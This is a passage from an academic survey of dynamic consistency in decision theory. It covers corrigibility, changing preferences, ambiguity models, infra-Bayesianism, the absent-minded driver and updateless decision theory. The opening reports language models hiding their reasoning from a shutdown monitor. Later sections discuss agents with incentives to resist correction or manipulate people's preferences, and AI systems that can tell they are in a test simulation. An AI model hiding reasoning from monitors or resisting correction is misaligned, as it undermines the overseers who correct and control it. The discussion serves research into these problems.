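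The naivety that kept the smoker in the last section from ever quitting is useful here because it leaves the agent open to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) achieves a similar openness by changing the goal. The agent can reject any update without penalty, but its reward for an action is what that action would be worth under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent then has no reason to prevent an update and a slight reason to accept one. Hudson reports that putting a version of this goal in the prompt made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. In the employer example, such an agent would accept an honest "B", but it would not give up any reward to ask, because it would score every option in the table at 5.

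### The link between evidence and goals

A fixed utility seems the better design so far. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) adds that an agent has an incentive to accept correction if it knows its estimate of utility may be wrong. One objection is that this design only moves the difficulty into the agent's prior, which has to link evidence to goals.

In the example, the agent knew that the leading question always gets an "A". If it instead wrongly believed that an employer who wants B would say so four times out of five, it would value the leading question at 7.4. It would then prefer that question to the honest one if asking the honest one reduced the payoff by 1, and the employer would get 5 instead of 7.

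Experience may not correct this mistake. As Everitt and colleagues explain in the paper on reward tampering, the agent never observes the right goal, so it cannot learn from its data how answers depend on goals, and the designer has to specify the link. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally, but answers that the agent has manipulated may not fit that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states a related problem in its title.

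Recent work shows how much these agents depend on the assumed link between what a person does and what they want. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for a setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but draws the goals from a distribution fixed in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from a person's action depends on that person's whole policy; a "yes", for example, means little from someone who says it to everything. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning what to do, so that their early choices are a poor guide to what they want. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings, and shows that in others no guarantee is possible.

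One reply is that an agent with a changing goal needs the same link, since a rule that turns the answer "A" into goal A also assumes something about what "A" means. That agent also has a motive to exploit any error in the rule. Under certain assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show, an agent with a fixed utility wants to influence the evidence only to make it more informative. (This is not always harmless, because the agent might interrogate people forcefully.)

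The counterfactual approach is another reply. An agent may be able to learn from experience what people would say under the default policy, so the designer need not specify how answers depend on goals. But the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. This could narrow the possible goals, though the agent would still need assumptions about how values fit together.

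All these replies assume that there is a fixed fact about what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a case where there isn't. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first and loves once he believes them. He would rate the first one at −100 and each later one at 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that always uses his initial preferences won't show him any, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one.

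Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is far too cautious. They suspect that no definitive standard of optimality exists when preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would instead restrict the system's policies based on people's preferences about how much it may change what they want. Bob could then forbid the system to convert him, but if his views on being influenced also change, someone still has to decide which of those views count.

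## Agents that hold several priors at once

An agent whose utility function never changes can still abandon its plan if it has more than one prior. Some theories of rational choice allow several priors because the evidence is often too limited to single out one probability distribution.

The standard example comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a bet pays 1 if it names the ball's colour. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know. No single prior fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely.

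### The worst-case rule and the reversal

Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In the model they use most often, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the agent has a set of priors C and values each option f by whichever prior is worst for it:

value of f = min over p in C of Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

The sum runs over the possible states s, which here are the three colours. Every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability of x, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

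| Bet | Expected payout | Worst case in advance | Worst case if the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | x | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − x | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The third column matches Ellsberg's preferences. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and can then choose between the last two bets.

1. In advance, it plans to take "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 to it, against 1/3 for "red or yellow".
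2. It hears that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The probability of red becomes (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + x), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black becomes x ÷ (1/3 + x), which lies between 0 and 2/3.
3. "Red or yellow" can now pay only if the ball is red, so its worst case is 1/3. "Black or yellow" can pay only if the ball is black, so its worst case is 0. The agent switches to "red or yellow".

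Both bets would have paid 1 on a yellow ball, so learning that the ball is not yellow only rules out a case in which they were equally good. Beforehand, the agent saw no reason for this to change its choice.

The reversal happens because black and yellow protect each other. If there are few black balls there are many yellow ones, so a bet on both colours is safe, but a bet on black alone is not. The proof that the best plan stays best split a plan's expected utility into a sum over branches. A worst case does not split up in this way:

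min [x + (2/3 − x)] = 2/3, but min x + min (2/3 − x) = 0

The prior that is worst for one branch is the best for the other.

### Why a better update rule is not enough

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, point out that the problem affects any rule that depends only on what the agent has learned, including the rule of updating every prior. Ellsberg's two pairs of bets differ only in whether both bets also pay on a yellow ball, so once yellow is ruled out, they offer the same choice between red and black. The agent's original preferences favour red in the first pair and black in the second, which violates the sure-thing principle.

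The agent must therefore give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, as in the dispute between Hammond and Machina. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, quoted in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022), says a theorist can have any two of three things: full freedom in modelling ambiguity, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. The alternative is "a little bit of each".

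### Restricting the set of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider took the compromise in 2003. They keep dynamic consistency and consequentialism but allow only certain sets of priors, which they call rectangular. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event E has occurred. Let C₁ contain its priors updated on E, and C₂ its priors updated on E not occurring. The original set C is rectangular if it consists of every combination

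α × p₁ + (1 − α) × p₂

where p₁ is in C₁, p₂ is in C₂, and α is anything between the lowest and highest probability the agent gives to E. The worst case can then be found one branch at a time, which makes backward induction possible again.

Ellsberg's set is not rectangular. The probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given that it is not yellow, but their product must always be 1/3. A rectangular set would also have to include the prior in which both are 1/3, which gives red a probability of 1/9, and the prior in which both are 1, which makes every ball red. Under this larger set, the worst-case probability of "black or yellow" is 0, while that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news, so it is consistent, but only because it behaves as if it didn't know that there are 30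 red balls.

Rectangular sets make more sense when the uncertainties are separate. For example, a ball drawn from one urn might determine which of two other urns to draw from, with nothing linking the contents of the three. Even then, as Savochkin and colleagues note, the solution works only when information arrives in a fixed order. An agent that might hear "not black" instead of "not yellow" needs a different set, and requiring consistency for every possible event again implies the sure-thing principle.

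The difficulty also arises in the smooth ambiguity model, which does not rely on worst cases. In this model, the agent assigns probabilities to its priors but dislikes variation in expected utility across them. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, except where only one of two stages is ambiguous, such an agent can satisfy both properties only if its dislike of this variation has a particular exponential form. Its beliefs must then also meet a condition similar to rectangularity.

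### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and let the update depend on what the agent planned or on the options it had. A worst-case agent could stay consistent by updating only some of its priors. If it planned to bet on "black or yellow", it might keep only the priors in which black is at least as likely as red. After it learns "not yellow", the lowest probability is 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent carries out its plan. If it had planned to bet on red, it could instead keep the priors in which red is at least as likely as black.

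They also work out an example for the smooth model. In the colours used here, the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn has 20 or 40 black balls. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the 20-ball possibility a weight of 0.417. Their rule gives it 0.459 if the agent had planned to bet on red, and 0.376 if it had planned to bet on "black or yellow". This difference is enough to make red the better bet in the first case and black in the second.

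Hanany and Klibanoff defend such rules by arguing that an agent choosing how to update before it knows anything would choose one of them, because no other way of updating does better by its original preferences. Under these rules, however, two agents with the same evidence and the same remaining options may choose differently because of what each would have received if the ball had been yellow. Savochkin and colleagues compare this to framing effects, in which irrelevant details of presentation change someone's choice. The comparison seems too harsh for the urn, because the payout on yellow made the original plan safe, but the agent does have to remember that payout after yellow has been ruled out.

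### What news the agent expects

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, denies that Ellsberg's preferences require either sacrifice. The usual argument assumes that the agent expects to learn whether the ball is yellow and nothing more. Hill's example is an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. The drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, and the individual chances of it performing well or badly are unknown, so bets on the result have the same structure as bets on the urn. The company might announce only whether the drug performed badly, but it might also publish the full results or nothing at all.

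An investor who may hear nothing has to plan for that case too. She can prefer one bet if she hears nothing and the other if she hears that the performance is not bad. Her preference today then matches her later preference in one of the two cases, which need not be the "not bad" case.

Hill proves that if the investor does expect exactly that announcement, dynamic consistency requires her priors to form a rectangular set. She would then not have Ellsberg's preferences in the first place. This argument is less convincing for the urn, because we can promise the agent that it will hear whether the ball is yellow, and it is hard to see why the promise should change what the agent believes about the number of red balls.

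### Refusing free information

A worst-case agent that foresees its own reversal would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Without that information, it takes "black or yellow", worth 2/3. If it will be informed, it knows that it will choose red whenever the ball is not yellow, which is equivalent to taking "red or yellow", worth 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to remain ignorant, whereas by Good's theorem an expected-utility agent would never pay to avoid free information.

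In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made aversion to information a central criticism of ambiguity models. They regard this aversion as unreasonable, and argue that the idea of ambiguity is in tension with natural requirements on choice over time.

Plan-dependent updating answers the first charge, since the informed agent still bets on "black or yellow" and the news does it no harm. Hill replies that an agent refuses information only if accepting it would compromise other information it expected to receive, in which case the information was not really free. Again, this relies on the agent's priors fitting the news it expects.

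Galanis defends a weaker standard. Information is weakly valuable if the agent would accept some mixture of what it would get with the information and what it would get without it. Many ambiguity-averse agents can meet this standard, but the agent with Ellsberg's urn does not if it updates every prior. If it receives a share a of the payout from "red or yellow" and the rest from "black or yellow", its worst case is 2/3 − a/3, so even a small share makes it worse off.

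### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel arrived at sets of priors through a different problem. A Bayesian learner can use only hypotheses it can compute with, but the real world includes things too complex for that, such as the learner itself and other agents as capable as it is. Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), calls this problem nonrealizability. Because the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses, the usual guarantees that it will learn the truth do not apply.

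Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with nothing assumed about the others. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0. The learner could not average these into one distribution, because the average would make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for the learner to represent.

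The learner does have an ordinary prior over the hypotheses themselves. It values a policy π at

Σ P(H) × min over μ in H of (expected utility of π under μ)

where H is a hypothesis and μ is one of the distributions it allows. If the world fits one of the hypotheses, the learner may be able to discover this and take advantage of it, even though it never finds an exact description of the world.

Since this is a worst-case rule, updating every distribution separately would lead to the same reversal as with the urn. For each distribution, Kosoy and Appel's learner therefore keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to add to 1. It also adds a constant equal to the expected utility of its plan on the branches that the observation has ruled out.

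For the urn, suppose the plan was "black or yellow" and the ball is not yellow. A yellow ball would have paid 1 and had a probability of 2/3 − x, so that is the constant. The two remaining choices are worth

black: x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, with a worst case of 1/3

These are the same values as before the draw, so the learner bets on black as planned. In general, the payoffs weighted by the retained probabilities, plus the constant, equal the whole plan's expected value in advance under that distribution. The learner is still comparing whole plans, although it now controls only one branch.

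Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the rule as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μ is a distribution, λ is its scale, and b is the constant so far. L is 1 on outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and g is the utility of each complete history. A final rescaling, which affects all options equally, corresponds to the division in Bayes' rule. If there is only one distribution, the constant is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice between them, so the learner behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

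An agent using this rule keeps to its plan by giving up consequentialism, since the payout on yellow still affects its choice between red and black. As Kosoy says in the interview, an agent could also choose its whole policy in advance and follow it. The update rule reproduces that policy one step at a time, so it is closely related to updateless choice, which the next section discusses.

### Learning guarantees and first experiments

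*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, covers decision processes in which the current state and action determine only a set of possible probabilities for the next state. With geometric discounting and no end date, at least one state policy is optimal for these processes. This fits the earlier result on rectangular sets, because the environment can choose afresh from its set at every step, so the worst case on one branch doesn't restrict the worst case on another.

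Much of the recent work asks how quickly a learner can find out which hypothesis is true. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start, but not how the environment would behave within it:

regret over T steps = T × (best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis) − expected total reward

Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduced this measure for bandit problems in which each arm has an unknown set of distributions. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to a much broader class of problems. One example is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move, but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. For two types of problem, the paper proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so a hundred times as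 many steps lead to only about ten times the regret, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with the same rate of growth for a special case, in which linear equations link the chosen arm to the possible average outcomes. The learner does not have to identify all these equations, since possibilities that the environment never uses do not hurt its performance. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

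Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The learner always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian learners in the comparison did worse in the worst case, but each was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2.

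A second, more informative test has two arms. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the learner has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but no prior over whether the world is risky. The table gives the median regret.

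| Learner | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the correct chance of risk | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian that reverses the two chances | 609.6 | not tested |

The infra-Bayesian learner avoids the huge losses of a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but it gives up reward when the world is safe. A regret of 39.6 is what 99 pulls of the worse arm would produce, at 0.4 each. Because the learner had no probability for the trap, it could not treat the trap as unlikely, so it avoided the better arm in worlds where that arm was almost always harmless.

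## Forgetful agents and agents whose policy is predicted

An agent with a single prior and a fixed utility can still disagree with its own plan if it forgets what it has done, or if something in its environment responds to what it would do. The proof that the best plan stays best does not cover either case, because it relies on changing the plan after one history while leaving everything else the same.

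### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes someone sitting in a bar late at night and planning the drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. A driver who misses both exits spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the two intersections apart, and at the second can't remember passing the first.

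Any plan must therefore treat both intersections alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Tossing a coin at each intersection is worth 1.25, because the driver sometimes continues once and then exits. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the plan's expected value is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose the driver sets out with this plan and comes to an intersection. The driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so the probability that this is the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If the driver now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, its expected value is

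3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

which is highest at p = 1/3. The new plan seems to be worth 1.8, and the old one only 1.6. So the driver now wants to exit twice as often as planned, despite having known all along that an intersection would come. The revision is also a mistake. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both intersections gets only 1 on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein find that the driver would stick to only one plan under this kind of re-optimising, which is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, which is lower than that of the plan made in the bar.

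The consistency proof fails at its first step, which requires each complete history to pass through exactly one of the shorter histories. Here, every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes through both intersections, so an average over intersections counts it twice. The original plan is therefore worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 on the road, although the driver has learned nothing about how the trip will end.

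The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry illustrate the double counting with lottery tickets in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger's trip has a 1/4 chance of ending at the last destination, and a $30 ticket pays $100 if it does. Buying one ticket before departure loses $5 on average. Buying one at every intersection gains $5 on average, because the passenger buys two tickets on every trip that reaches the last destination. The passenger is right to accept different odds on the road than before departure, so a change in betting odds does not show irrationality.

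### Controlling only the present turn

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the driver's case is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there. The calculation that led to 1/3 assumed that the driver was also choosing for the other intersection.

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, whatever happens at this one. Exiting now is worth

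3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

After continuing at the first intersection, the driver can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, so continuing now is worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

For any planned probability p of continuing, the value of each action is the sum of what it is worth at the two intersections, weighted by how often the driver reaches them. Continuing is worth (4 − 3p) + p = 4 − 2p, and exiting is worth 4p. The difference is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the plan's value, 4p − 3p². At the best plan the slope is zero, so neither action is better. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the gain from departing from a plan just once is a derivative of the plan's value. An optimal plan therefore always passes this test.

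A bad plan can pass the test too. Suppose a driver comes to two identical junctions and gets 2 for turning left at both, 1 for turning right at both and nothing otherwise. Always turning right passes the test, because turning left at only one junction would earn nothing. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to their critics, reports that Aumann and his co-authors accept this consequence. A forgetful driver can coordinate the two turns only by planning them before setting out.

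The reply also depends on the driver giving a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another rule, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the intersections it includes. Under the best plan, this rule gives a probability of 2/3 instead. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver would want to change the plan after all.

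They find both rules reasonable but show that someone who uses the second can lose money. Suppose a traveller makes one stop if a coin lands heads and two identical stops if it lands tails. At any stop, the second rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the traveller accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Because the traveller accepts the bet twice after tails, the average result over both outcomes of the toss is a loss of 45 cents.

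The main dispute is whether the driver may treat the other turn as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who changes their mind at one intersection should expect to act differently at another that looks exactly the same. They also think the problem is most serious for a driver who can't randomise. That driver plans to continue, so they should think they are equally likely to be at either intersection. Exiting is then worth 2 and continuing only 1. But a driver who would exit at any intersection must be at the first one and should continue, so neither choice passes the one-turn test.

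In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa argues that we should describe decision problems so that nobody faces the same choice twice on one path. He treats the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which of them acts first. The agents have a stable arrangement in which both continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the agents also have one in which one always exits and the other always continues. This second arrangement is worth 2 on average, more than any forgetful driver can achieve, so the two descriptions are not equivalent.

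All sides agree that 2/3 is the best plan to make in the bar, but they disagree about what reason the driver has to follow it on the road.

This matters in practice because designers sometimes want an agent to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and must delete what it learned about everyone it turned down. Similarly, an AI system being tested in a simulation should not remember having been there before or be able to tell that it is there now. Finding the best plan for such agents is NP-hard, and a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny problems. Faster methods handled much larger problems, but they search only for plans that pass the one-turn test.

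### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that remembers everything can disagree with its plan in a similar way. In a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You know all this, and the coin has landed tails.

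| Policy | After heads | After tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the best policy is to pay. After tails, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of zero. An agent that acts on its posterior then refuses, because paying costs $100 and brings nothing.

Switching from paying to refusing saves $100 after tails but loses $10,000 after heads. In advance, the saving is worth $50 and the loss $5,000. The consistency proof would compare the two policies only on the tails branch, where they differ. That comparison would include the saving but leave out the loss, so refusing would wrongly come out as the better policy. The agent's memory and posterior are both correct, but the proof is valid only if what happens after one history does not depend on what the policy would do after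 another, and the predictor makes this false.

The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts correctly with probability q, a policy of paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

The agent has a reason to refuse, because it already knows how the coin landed and paying would only lose it $100. But agents who would pay end up richer on average, so anyone offered a binding contract to pay would sign it before the toss. The choice is hard for an agent that never had the chance to sign, perhaps because it heard about the predictor only after the toss.

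### Updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent pays. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and takes the action that policy gives for its actual history. It never uses a posterior to choose again. This is like resolute choice when new evidence arrives, and the infra-Bayesian update rule has a similar effect.

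Despite its name, the theory lets an agent learn, because the agent's policy depends on the whole history. In the slot machine problems, an updateless agent stops playing the risky arm after a first failure, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. The consistency proof shows that the two perform equally well whenever its premises hold.

Wei Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, applies the theory to that problem. Dai treats the driver's decision as one procedure that runs at each intersection the driver reaches, with a fresh random input each time. The procedure with the highest average payoff exits for one third of the possible inputs. If the driver can't randomise, the best procedure is to continue. The theory selects the best plan in both cases, whereas several plans or none can pass the one-turn test.

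The calculation never uses the probability of being at the first intersection. Wei Dai admits that this is unsatisfying, since a driver at an intersection surely has some opinion about which one it is. A commenter on the post tried to restore that probability by letting it vary with p, which makes the driver's expected payoff at an intersection

(8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p)

This is highest at p = 0.53, which has an expected payoff of 1.28 when evaluated before the trip. The commenter then explained that maximising it is wrong because it counts a trip through both intersections twice, although the trip yields only one payoff. The formula works for bets settled at each intersection, like the forgetful passenger's.

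### Actions and policies as evidence

An agent that updates might still reach the right policy if it treated its own choices as evidence. Philosophers discuss this idea mainly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

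In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what you should expect on learning that you have taken it. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it is full, so the theory recommends taking only that box. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so this theory recommends taking both. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31% favoured taking both and 21% taking one.

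Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend the two theories to agents that act repeatedly. They add a hidden state that can influence both the agent's actions and its observations. The theories differ in how they calculate the probability of the next observation o after history h:

- action-evidential: P(o | h, a), which treats the next action a as evidence about the hidden state
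- policy-evidential: P(o | h, a, π), which also treats everything the agent plans to do later as evidence
- causal: P(o | h, do(a)), where "do" means that the choice of a is no evidence about the hidden state

Causal decision theory has only one sequential form, because intervening on later actions reveals nothing about earlier observations.

Their example of the difference involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats, and so more likely to pet kittens. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Merely planning not to pet a kitten seems a poor reason to skip a medical test. Critics of evidential reasoning would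 say that actually declining to pet one is also a poor reason, since it can't cure anyone.

Treating a whole policy as evidence does not make an agent updateless. Everitt and colleagues require each action to be best given the history that has actually occurred. After the coin lands tails in the counterfactual mugging, both evidential agents know the result, and no plan they make now can give them evidence of a better one, so they refuse to pay.

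Their "Newcomb with Looking" leads to a similar result. The agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. It foresees this and avoids looking. Good's theorem does not apply here, because the contents depend on what the agent would do after seeing them. An updateless agent can look, because it takes only the opaque box even when it sees the money.

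In another variant, a causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, if it can sign before the prediction is made. The contract gives it a reason to take one box, so the predictor fills that box and the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents take one box without a contract.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore a way for causal agents to do without the contract as well. A predictor might work by running a simulation of the agent, which would then be unable to tell whether it was the simulation or the real thing. If it thinks each equally likely, taking one box is better by

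0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

because in the simulation its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. This turns prediction into a kind of forgetting. Like the driver, the agent makes the same decision at two points and doesn't know which one it has reached.

The same reasoning can support paying in the counterfactual mugging. If the predictor simulates the agent after heads to see how it would respond to tails, an agent asked for $100 has an even chance of being in the simulation. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the coin toss.

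Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can support the best policy in many other problems, even where nobody runs a simulation. Their methods require the predictor's response to vary continuously with the agent's probabilities of acting. If the response can jump, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation would lead a causal agent to the best policy. The approach is also demanding, because even an agent that is certain it is real, and is merely the subject of a psychologist's report, has to believe it might be a thought in the psychologist's mind.

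### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

An agent that doesn't reach the best policy by reasoning from its posterior might still learn it from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments where rewards and transitions depend on both the action the agent takes and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

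One of their examples is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving gets better results in the data. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers find out and start cutting them off. Trips become slower, and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment measured the value of driving carefully when other drivers couldn't predict it, but not the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

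Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and, in the long run, take the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy.

A ratifiable policy can be bad. In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking both boxes pays 5 more on average than taking one, whatever the agent's policy. The learner can therefore settle only on taking both, for a reward of 5, although always taking one box would bring 10.

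Ratifiability resembles the one-turn test for the driver, but the optimal policy always passes the one-turn test and is not always ratifiable. The driver's policy has effects only at intersections, and the test includes all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the policy also affects the prediction. The learner doesn't count that effect as a consequence of its action, but the simulation argument adds it back in.

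Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death uses your policy to predict which city you will choose and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. A learner that takes the action that looks better, except for increasingly rare experiments, can't follow this policy, so it cannot converge.

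A softmax learner is more likely to choose actions it estimates to be better, but it doesn't always choose the best one, so it can mix. In a variant of the problem where the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, the learner reliably found this policy in simulations, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, its estimates push it away again. They prove that it almost surely never converges.

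They suspect that the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. The penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In simulations, one kind of learner kept changing its favourite move, and each phase lasted longer than the last. They have not found a proof for this game.

Learners can avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a learner usually ends up with the best of the policies it considers. It would try taking one box for a while, then both, and find that the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 5. After many counterfactual muggings, it could discover that paying earns $4,950 on average. But there are far more policies than actions, and the learner needs repeated experience of each one, so an agent that faces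 a problem only once has to rely on its prior.

### Which prior should govern

The advice to follow the policy that was best by the prior is incomplete unless it specifies which prior to use. The choice seems easy for the coin toss, because everyone agrees that a fair coin had a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Suppose the predictor instead uses the trillionth decimal digit of π, counting even as heads and odd as tails. The agent works out that the digit is odd, and the predictor asks for $100.

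An agent that had not yet calculated the digit would have given each case a probability of 1/2, and under that prior the best policy is to pay. But in standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has a probability of 1. Under a prior that follows this rule, the digit is certain to be odd, so paying is certain to lose $100.

Agents with limited computing power start out ignorant of most mathematics, so there is a case for using a prior that reflects this. Such a prior is hard to specify because it has to assign probabilities to logically impossible situations and to what the predictor would do in them. It also needs a limit on how ignorant the agent is, because an agent that doubts simple arithmetic could pay for the sake of worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5.

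A similar question arises for ordinary facts. Cole Wyeth objected in 2025 that updateless choice binds an agent to its early mistakes. Imagine a benefactor who, if he exists, gives $10,000 to any agent that would have paid $100 in a world without him. At first, the agent gives him a 2% chance of existing. A policy of paying is then worth

0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102

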